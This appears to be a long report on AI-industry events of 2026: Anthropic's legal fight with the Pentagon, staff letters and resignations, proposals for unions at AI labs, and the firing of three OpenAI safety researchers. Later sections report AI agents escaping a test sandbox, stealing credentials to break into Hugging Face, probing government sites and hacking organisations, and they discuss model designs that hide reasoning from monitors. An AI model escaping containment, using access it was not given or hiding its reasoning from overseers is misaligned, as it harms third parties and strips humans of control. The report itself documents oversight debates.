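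Much depends on whether the government is demanding an existing product or a new one. The regulations let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without the contract limits, it could argue that it wanted the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of its service and that it sold no unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

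Forced retraining is harder to defend because a retrained Claude looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology, but courts have been sceptical when officials claim broad powers under ambiguous laws. Rozenshtein compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York rejected one of those attempts, but the Pentagon would start from a better position because the FBI had relied on a weaker law.

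Anthropic could also argue that its choices in training are a form of speech. Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026) contend in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, a brief supporting the company, that the First Amendment protects those choices. If they are right, an order to remove the safeguards would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled the question.

An order to keep an existing service running probably fits the Act fairly well, since a defence order can take priority over other customers' orders. An order to develop an unspecified future model would raise the same difficulties as forced retraining, and the government would also have trouble proving that a company had deliberately done the research badly.

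The Act is much less suited to compelling individual employees. Its priority power excludes employment contracts, so the president couldn't use it to order an engineer to keep working at Anthropic. The allocation power mentions services, but using it to compel a named person's labour would be a bold use of an untested power. In practice the order would go to the company, which could face criminal penalties for disobeying and would have a strong reason to discipline or replace employees who refused. Those employees could still resign, and if enough did, Anthropic might be unable to comply, though it would have to convince a court that it had tried.

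Rozenshtein expected that a company given a formal order would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which can sometimes take only days. Staff refusals could matter a good deal during that time, since retraining and testing a model may take longer than getting a first ruling. They would matter less if the government only wanted to keep using the model it already had. He also noted that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone made Anthropic give in. Anthropic did not give in, and the government excluded the company instead of compelling it.

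### When a government treats the makers' control as a danger

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin suspended the designation before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other. The appeals court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

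On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law at issue in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. She read this as covering secret acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She accepted that many software suppliers could slip something harmful into an update, but found no reason to think Anthropic would.

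The government's evidence about Anthropic's intentions was thin. It relied on the company's statements to the press and on a conversation in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software contractor. Michael did not identify anything the executive or anyone else had done to stop that use, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it. The government still used the executive's question in its case for treating the company as a threat to national security.

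The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerned a 2018 supply-chain law whose definition of risk covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

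By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

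Henderson's distinction matters to anyone who might refuse work openly. If a government may treat a declared safeguard much as it treats a hidden flaw, a company gains less by being honest about its limits. Companies that want military contracts may also keep known objectors away from the work or discourage them from asking questions, which would leave fewer people who understand a military project and might refuse to take part. However, the ruling didn't punish any employee, and it applies only to Pentagon work.

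The government's fears also weaken the case for compulsion. If the Pentagon worries about a poisoned update, it has little reason to order unwilling engineers to retrain the model, especially if its testers might miss something the engineers put in. Open objection by staff may therefore make a government less likely to force a company to cooperate and more likely to drop it. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has assessed that figure.

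Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's ban was still in force when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

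### "We Will Not Be Divided" and the rival developers

Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". Employees at two of them, Google and OpenAI, responded with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", in which they asked their leaders to stand with Anthropic and refuse the same demands. The Pentagon could bargain with each company separately, and each had reason to fear that a competitor would accept. A coalition of labour groups made a similar appeal.

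Their employers made deals with the Pentagon anyway. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and Google signed in April. xAI had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor that had just taken the work.

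Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic on 13 March, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The brief gave judges an argument but did not withhold anyone's labour. The open letter likewise appealed to executives without threatening to stop work, so they could refuse it with little immediate consequence.

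The staffing model from the start of this report also applies to companies. Suppose four developers could supply a suitable AI model and the Pentagon needs only one, so all four must refuse to block it. If each has an even chance of refusing and they decide independently, the chance of a block is about 6%. If each refuses 90% of the time, it is about 66%. If the four commit to act as one, those figures rise to 50% and 90%. The letter was an attempt to get that kind of commitment, but employees couldn't make it on their companies' behalf.

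The substitutes were imperfect, though. The Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and contractors had built Claude into some of their own products. Agencies' interest in Mythos suggests that a rival's model could not replace Anthropic's best one for every purpose. A single developer may therefore have leverage while it is ahead, at least for tasks where the lead matters. Anthropic had less leverage in this dispute because Hegseth wanted to establish that no supplier should restrict lawful military use, and he was ready to give up a good model to do so.

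### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Trump and Hegseth both objected that a private company was trying to tell the armed forces how to fight. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more calmly that decisions about war should remain with officials accountable to the president and the public. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei or the researchers who trained Claude. The think tank also says that a supplier that can withhold or change a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

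This argument is strongest where a company would have a say during an operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, officers might have had to wait for a company's permission in an emergency. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms, but having to phone a company for an exception, even occasionally, would be a poor arrangement for the military.

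The usual reply is that a supplier who refuses certain terms, like an engineer who declines a task, doesn't decide what the military may do. The Pentagon remained free to buy from others, as Lin said and Anthropic accepted. Amodei publicly acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had offered to help it switch suppliers.

Congress is also part of elected government, and Rozenshtein argues that it should set the rules for military AI and that the dispute arose because it had not. A contract for "all lawful uses" lets executive officials do anything Congress has not prohibited, including surveillance that was impractical when Congress wrote the law. Anthropic's limits were a private substitute for legislation. They were better than nothing if one shares the company's fears, but a successor to Amodei as chief executive could have removed them.

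The reply is weaker when there are fewer suppliers. If Anthropic had been the only company able to provide such a model, its refusal would have been close to a veto over the military's use of AI, and the objection about accountability would have been much harder to answer. Because OpenAI, xAI and later Google were willing to sell, Anthropic could more plausibly say that it had only declined a contract, but its refusal also did much less to prevent the uses it opposed.

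## Resigning or organising in 2026

The Google and OpenAI employees who backed Anthropic in February could not stop their employers from selling to the Pentagon. In the summer and autumn, staff at the leading labs argued about the broader question of whether their companies should keep making AI more capable at the current speed. More than a thousand of them signed a letter to the government. A few resigned publicly, and others began to discuss bargaining collectively with their employers.

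### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the United States to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce the next ones. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wanted the tools to be ready if a slowdown became necessary. Signing did not commit anyone to stop work.

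Several signatories were among the most senior people in the industry, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI accepted that the world would need to slow AI development "at some point in the future". So managers and staff were making a joint request to the government rather than trying to restrain an employer. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one lab from slowing down by itself.

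By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, had kept their names private, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. That is a lot for a letter that some of their own bosses had signed. Some may only have wanted to avoid attention online, but others were probably worried about their careers. The letter was still useful to anyone who hoped to organise staff later, because 867 people had publicly told their colleagues that they were worried.

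### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His posts drew more than 100 million views. He also urged other researchers to consider "what the next few years will actually feel like", Fortune (2026) reported.

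Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar statements that week. According to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, one employee wrote in a private group chat at Anthropic that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying".

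Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, said in January 2025 that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", according to Fortune (2025). Earlier in 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", which Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* called cryptic. Neither warning caused nearly as strong a reaction as Coxon's. Coxon was blunter than Sharma, and he wrote less than two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so readers had a recent example of AI systems out of control. He also gave up money by leaving before his stock options vested, Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*.

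As a pretraining researcher, Coxon was one of the operators, but Anthropic could evidently manage without him. Zvi noted on 19 November that the company had released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and was about to list its shares. Coxon's influence came from his audience, and it might have been much the same if he had worked on something less essential.

### Talks between companies

Staff from different AI companies had been meeting since July. Nine of the dozen employees who spoke to The New York Times said that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered after the Hugging Face incident to discuss what to do. After Coxon resigned, employees at several labs talked in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and a few joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Some urged their top executives to pause development.

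On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It had started as an informal project to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She asked people thinking of leaving to also consider "how to use your leverage in staying". The July letter had treated competition between labs as a problem for governments, but the Coalition's founders thought employees could act on it themselves.

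Executives soon said much of what their staff wanted to hear. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. But on the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause".

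### What staff pressure changed

The order of events suggests that the employees had little to do with the pauses. OpenAI announced on 18 August, three weeks before Coxon resigned, that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Axios attributes that pause to the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic, some of whose models had hacked three organisations during tests, had also recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to PBS. When OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September, the Associated Press linked it to incidents in which the company's agents had probed government websites.

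Both companies had reasons to act besides pressure from their employees. An AI company whose agents attack strangers may face lawsuits and investigations, and it can't safely continue the same training until it knows what went wrong. Staff may have argued for longer or broader pauses and may have won some of those arguments in private. But nobody has published evidence of a pause that began because employees threatened to leave or refused to work.

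The employees more plausibly had some influence on what executives said. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's posts, while Anthropic's staff were openly agreeing with Coxon. But Amodei had already signed the July letter, and Pachocki had written two days before Coxon resigned that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Coxon may have led executives who already held these views to state them sooner and more strongly. The effects of the incidents and of staff pressure are also hard to separate completely, because Coxon said that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had increased his worries before something "snapped" and he decided to leave.

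His resignation probably had its greatest effect on public attention. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the pollster David Shor as saying that AI had gained as much importance for voters in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues he tracked. One campaigner had arranged a meeting about AI risk with a single representative, and other members of Congress crowded in. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune (2026). There was also a backlash. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes long social media threads attacking former employees who had issued warnings, and argues that industry insiders helped to promote the threads.

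### The argument over leaving

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought too many people were urging others to follow Coxon. In his essay "Against SURA", he called this position "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By his definition, its supporters think a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if its rivals continue, and a country must restrict AI even if others do not. They also think worried employees should quit, whether they work on making models more capable or safer, and even if their company is better than its competitors.

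Zvi disagrees with Alexander on this but summarises Alexander's argument fairly. Both men would prefer a worldwide pause, which Alexander calls Plan A. Alexander thinks it probably won't happen, so he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival depends on what he calls Plan C. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes this plan in four steps. The companies that care most about alignment extend their lead. They agree to pause when AI is about to become extremely dangerous. They then work on making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Plan C needs careful people inside the leading companies, and Alexander objects to SURA because it calls for those people to leave.

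Careful staff who resign could be a serious loss for a lab. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are careful enough to help hold back a dangerous model. If 50 of them quit and one in ten of their replacements is equally careful, the lab ends up with 55 careful researchers. It is short 5% of its researchers until it replaces them, but it has 45% fewer careful ones for as long as it hires this way. A commenter on the online essay *Do you work at an AI lab?* argued similarly that a researcher who quits would probably be replaced by someone almost as good at research who cares far less about the risk.

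This assumes that the 100 would do some good if they stayed. OpenAI's safety researchers could not get the chips they had been promised, and a researcher who has spent years making models more capable may never find the right moment to object. The effect of quitting also depends on the job, since a lab loses safety work when an alignment researcher leaves but mostly just slows down when an engineer leaves a cluster team. Zvi accepts that actions that help bring about a global pause generally hurt Plan C, but says that particular actions often don't. Robert O'Callahan's resignation from Google is a plausible example. He left because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and it is hard to see how finishing them would have let him make a model safer.

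Zvi also thinks that some people could sensibly leave and campaign while others stay. He agrees that a global pause may never happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. In his view, the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, but this doesn't mean that each person or group must. He accepts that Plan C would suffer if everyone concerned about safety left, but he is not sure that a few more departures would do any harm.

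Much of the disagreement is about how likely Plan C is to work. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Alexander puts the overall chance of disaster at 25% and gives a really good version of Plan C a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who had earlier criticised Anthropic's security, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If Alexander is right, a resignation that weakens Plan C could do great harm. Someone who expects Plan C to fail nine times out of ten will see much less harm in quitting, and will value almost anything that makes a global pause more likely.

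Zvi's claim that public resignations "obviously" work is too confident. Coxon's resignation did get politicians' attention, but Adler and Sharma had said similar things with much less effect, so the claim rests heavily on one success in unusually good conditions. Later resignations will probably also achieve less, since newspapers will give the fiftieth researcher to quit far less space than the first, even though her departure is as great a loss to the lab. But Alexander's stronger claim, that such resignations make even a global pause less likely, looks wrong, because legislators who had ignored the subject have begun to ask about it since September.

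Zvi's moral starting point is that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He rejects the excuse that somebody else would build it anyway, and he is right that people could use it to justify nearly any harmful job in a competitive industry. Alexander offers a more specific reason for staying, that the employee's presence makes a catastrophe less likely. An employee who cannot name anything she has changed, or any decision she could realistically affect later, probably doesn't have that justification.

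Vitalik, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects to Plan C itself because people on every side of a race think they are the good ones, so a rule that lets the good ones accelerate lets everyone accelerate. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice was a pause by everyone and his second was a pause agreed between the most careful companies, though he accepted that those companies might fail to agree. Pace, who finds Alexander's position deeply distasteful, was still disputing his analogies on 3 December.

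*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests that, rather than stopping for good or racing on, a lab could pause its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals did not pause too. This would keep careful people in the company. But managers would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals were really pausing, and Irving admits that companies don't tend to act on such evidence. Employees can make conditional threats too, offering to stay if the company changes something and to leave if it doesn't. A researcher who does this alone may only lose her job, so the tactic works better for a group.

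### Alexander's proposal that staff organise

In November Alexander took up that possibility on Astral Codex Ten, after the argument over SURA had put him in contact with people organising AI staff. He proposed that safety-minded employees form unions, or councils if they found the word "union" too hostile. He first argues that if a dozen top researchers threaten to walk out, the company will want to negotiate regardless of the law, because each researcher is worth tens of millions of dollars and is nearly irreplaceable.

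A venture capitalist had made a similar case in early 2025, in Brookings' *Researchers United?*. He had heard from an accomplished AI technologist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He thought staff could press for a seat on the board or for works councils, bodies through which employees in some countries advise management. But he pointed out that executives control the budgets, which can run to billions of dollars for a single model, and that probably no employee could stop a release alone.

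Alexander's most original idea is that staff at different labs could make demands together. In his example, OpenAI's leaders order researchers to build a "looped transformer", a design whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor. The researchers object, and Altman answers that Anthropic will build one first if they refuse. OpenAI's staff then ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If they would, neither company has to worry about losing to the other, and an executive who privately dislikes the design has a reason to drop it.

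A deal between two unions addresses the excuse that competition prevents anyone from slowing down, but it requires both to keep their promises. If each has a two-in-three chance of holding out, there is only a 44% chance that both will. Alexander accepts that Meta or the Chinese lab DeepSeek could still build the design. He hopes the deal would give the rest of the industry a standard to adopt, or give a government a starting point. That seems possible, but it makes the unions' success depend on the same authorities that had declined to act before.

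Alexander also thinks an organised staff could make a company's promises believable. Executives struggle to convince anyone that they will keep a safety commitment, because nobody inside the company can enforce it. A union that would investigate broken promises and make trouble over them could restrain dishonest executives and help honest ones be believed. Neither Google's weapons pledge nor OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute had such an enforcer. The union would need to know what the company was doing, so Alexander suggests that it demand figures on how compute is divided and how fast AI is speeding up research. Its members would also have to be willing to publicise a broken promise even when that might lower the value of their own shares.

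An organisation of all employees might not put safety first. OpenAI's staff were strongly united in 2023, and they used their strength to restore a chief executive whom the board distrusted. The groups Alexander has in mind avoid part of this problem because they do not need a majority. He and the organisers do not expect them to seek a formal ballot or recognition by the company. But a small group has to rely less on the law and more on its members being hard to replace.

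### What American labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven Baltimore machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing workshop. Alexander is therefore broadly right that the Act would protect two researchers behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union", provided that they were employees under the Act and their complaint concerned their work.

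Many of the most important people in a lab may not be employees under the Act, which excludes supervisors. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline or assign other workers, or to direct them while answering for the results. Someone who spends only about a tenth of her working time on this can count. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers, the people who make a company's policies and put them into effect. Professional staff who are neither supervisors nor managers have the same protection as other employees, however well paid they are.

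The law probably protects an engineer who repairs faults in a training run and has nobody reporting to her. It may well not protect a senior operator who decides which engineers work on which part of the run and takes the blame if they fail. Hubinger is probably excluded because he leads a team, and so are most of the directors and vice presidents who signed the Google letter in April. A company can lawfully fire excluded staff like these for joining a strike, even though they are among the hardest to replace and so have some of the most leverage.

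Researchers' influence over their work could also weaken their legal right to unionise. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that Yeshiva University's professors were managers, because in practice they decided what the university taught and whom it admitted. Researchers at AI labs often choose their own projects, so a lab's lawyers could argue that they are managers too. A staff council with a real say over which models to train or release would strengthen that argument.

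The purpose of a strike also affects whether the law protects the strikers. Alexander notes that safety demands are often also demands about work, such as those concerning whistleblower protection or the size of a safety team. He suggests that organisers begin with AI systems that automate AI research, because these threaten the researchers' own jobs and could worry colleagues who don't fear extinction. A strike against a military contract or for a global pause would be much harder to present as a dispute about working conditions. Such a strike would not be a crime, but the company could fire the strikers. Arguing that human extinction would also worsen working conditions does not help because, as Alexander explains, the law is unlikely to treat a general disaster as a workplace issue unless it harms the workplace more than everything else.

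Under American law, employees who jointly refuse part of their job while still working and drawing pay are usually engaged in a partial strike, which the National Labor Relations Act does not protect. Engineers who stopped all work over unsafe staffing levels might therefore have more protection than engineers who refused only to deploy one dangerous model. Yet the second group would do less damage to the company, and their refusal would be closer to what an insider check is supposed to be.

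Even in a lawful strike, the employer can hire permanent replacements. The strikers remain entitled to return when suitable jobs open, but that may take years. In an unfair-labour-practice strike, however, which is one caused by the employer's own breach of labour law, strikers can get their jobs back when they offer to return. This is one reason unions like to call such strikes. About 14,000 security guards at the Californian offices of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic authorised one in September, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The guards work for contractors and are much easier to replace than researchers, but they have an established union to call a strike.

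Joint demands by staff at different companies raise another legal problem. AI executives fear that agreeing to slow down together would break antitrust law, two people told the New York Times. Unions are exempt from much of that law, which is why Alexander wants them to negotiate. But in 1945 the Supreme Court held that a union loses the exemption if it joins with companies to shut out competitors. If Altman and Amodei quietly encouraged their staff to strike a deal that the two men could not lawfully make themselves, a court might see the unions as a cover. Alexander recognises that his example may be only borderline legal. He would welcome the publicity of a court case and thinks it might last longer than the time left before AI matches people, but employees with careers and mortgages may reasonably be more cautious.

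### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

Alexander relies mainly on the idea that an employer will not fire workers it cannot replace, but in 1981 the American government did. About 13,000 air traffic controllers, roughly three-quarters of the total, went on strike on 3 August for higher pay and a shorter week. They had good reason to think they could not be replaced, because training a controller usually took years and aircraft could not fly safely without them. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. Most did not, and on 5 August he fired 11,345 of them and barred them from working as government controllers again.

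Planes kept flying because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had prepared for a strike. It cut traffic at the busiest airports so that fewer people could handle what remained, and about 3,000 supervisors and some 900 military controllers joined the staff who had not struck. By the government's count, airlines were soon operating about three-quarters of their normal flights. The FAA expected to rebuild its workforce in two years, but it took closer to ten. The government did not lift the ban on rehiring the strikers until 1993, long after their union had ceased to exist.

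The air traffic controllers were as scarce as they believed, but they still lost their jobs. Reagan accepted years of disruption to establish that federal employees could not strike, much as Pete Hegseth accepted the loss of Claude in 2026. The controllers had also overlooked how many other people could do some of their work. An AI company has managers who used to be engineers, and it may have a partner such as Microsoft whose staff know its systems. It could also do less, as the FAA did, for instance by keeping its current models in service and postponing the next one.

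Most of the important differences between AI researchers and the air traffic controllers Reagan fired in 1981 favour the researchers. Federal law prohibited the controllers from striking, whereas private employees may strike. The controllers had only one possible employer for most of their skills, but a fired AI researcher could join a rival within days. The FAA had no competitor, so it could recover slowly, while a lab that took even one year to rebuild its training teams might never catch up. An AI company acting alone would therefore probably be much more reluctant than Reagan was to fire its best researchers. The comparison with 1981 would be much closer if a government had taken control of the lab or was prepared to protect it from its rivals.

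Alexander's claim is therefore plausible for a small group of exceptional researchers at a company in a close race. It is less plausible for ordinary engineers, or in any dispute where the employer cares more about authority than speed. A company could also fire two or three organisers, which would lose it little and might frighten the rest of the staff. OpenAI had already dismissed three safety researchers in October over a leak that Alexander believes they were not responsible for, which showed staff that scarce skills did not always protect individuals.

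### Pay, shares and the public offerings

High pay makes AI researchers powerful and gives them a lot to lose. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, some can command packages worth a billion dollars. Much of this usually comes as shares that vest over several years, so anyone who quits or is fired early loses the unvested shares. A Meta worker told Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, that until recently most colleagues had felt no need to organise because they saw high pay with some chance of a layoff as a "fair deal". They changed their minds after Meta began recording their keystrokes to train AI models and laid off about a tenth of its staff. More than 1,600 signed a petition against the tracking, but they were protesting their own treatment rather than the dangers of AI.

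A researcher who has already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign, but one who joined last year may not be able to. Resigning is also harder for foreign staff, because holders of the common H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days to find another employer or leave the country. Coxon resigned without waiting for his options, and Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, praised his integrity for giving up the money. By November Coxon had also pledged to donate his equity. Both reports can be true if, for example, he still held shares from his time at OpenAI. Either way, his losses made it harder for critics to say that he was frightening people for profit.

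The two companies' plans to sell shares to the public gave staff a strong reason to stay quiet, because a scandal could reduce the price of shares they had waited years to sell. But a threat to leave is also most damaging before an offering. Companies have to tell investors about serious risks in the prospectus, and a company that depends on a few hundred researchers would have trouble explaining that some of them were about to strike. In principle, Anthropic's employees had unusual leverage in the weeks before 19 November, but there is no public sign that they tried to use it as a group.

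Companies commonly stop employees from selling shares for about six months after a public offering. If Anthropic's terms are typical, many of its staff will be able to sell their vested shares from about May 2027, and those who have stayed for the money will then find it easier to leave or to risk dismissal. That may be late for Alexander's purposes, because he warned that AI systems able to do AI research could start to make these employees obsolete as early as 2027 and urged them to act soon.

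### Organising in December 2026

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was still at an early stage at the end of the year. Alexander wrote in November that it was supporting interested employees and looking into ways to do more, and he gave an email address for people who wanted to join the organisers. For those who preferred to leave or report wrongdoing, he recommended Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers legal advice and can help them threaten to resign before they do so. By early December, no group of researchers at an American lab had publicly announced a strike. The union closest to winning recognition at a frontier developer was the one at Google DeepMind in London.

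Executives, meanwhile, had taken some steps themselves. OpenAI had announced its outside assessors, a version of one promise that Alexander wanted unions to enforce. Zvi reported in *AI #197* on 4 December that Amodei had published a second essay, setting out what he thought AI legislation should include and what Anthropic had already done without waiting for it. Employees who wanted a slower pace could welcome these steps, but their companies had decided how far to go. OpenAI and Anthropic had also released more capable models since September.

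## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers and what the law protects

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had spent the summer arguing for more outside scrutiny of its models. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had helped investigate how the company's own agents broke into Hugging Face. The third, Jasmine Wang, had signed the July letter on pacing. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, and they say the reasons it gave were pretexts. Even if they are right, the law might not help them much, because most American whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking, and a company can develop a dangerous AI system without breaking any law.

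### What the staff knew about the Hugging Face break-in

In July, during a test of hacking skills, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can work on a task by themselves for long periods, then used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. They were looking for information they needed for a task, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. California's attorney general says the attack lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

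OpenAI's researchers used the agents' written reasoning to investigate. Since late 2024 the company has offered models that work through a problem on an internal scratchpad, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that the chain of thought gave a "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions" and that developers should preserve it. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

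OpenAI also agreed to work with METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak METR's main technical contact. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help go through the logs.

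The outside researchers published their findings in late August. They revealed the scale of the attack, though they called their investigation "brief". Jacob Coxon read the report with alarm days before he left Anthropic. People outside OpenAI therefore learned about a serious failure through an inquiry the company had approved, without anyone having to resign first, although OpenAI had also set the inquiry's limits.

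### How the three lost their jobs

That summer, some people at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

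On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages to an outside researcher to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

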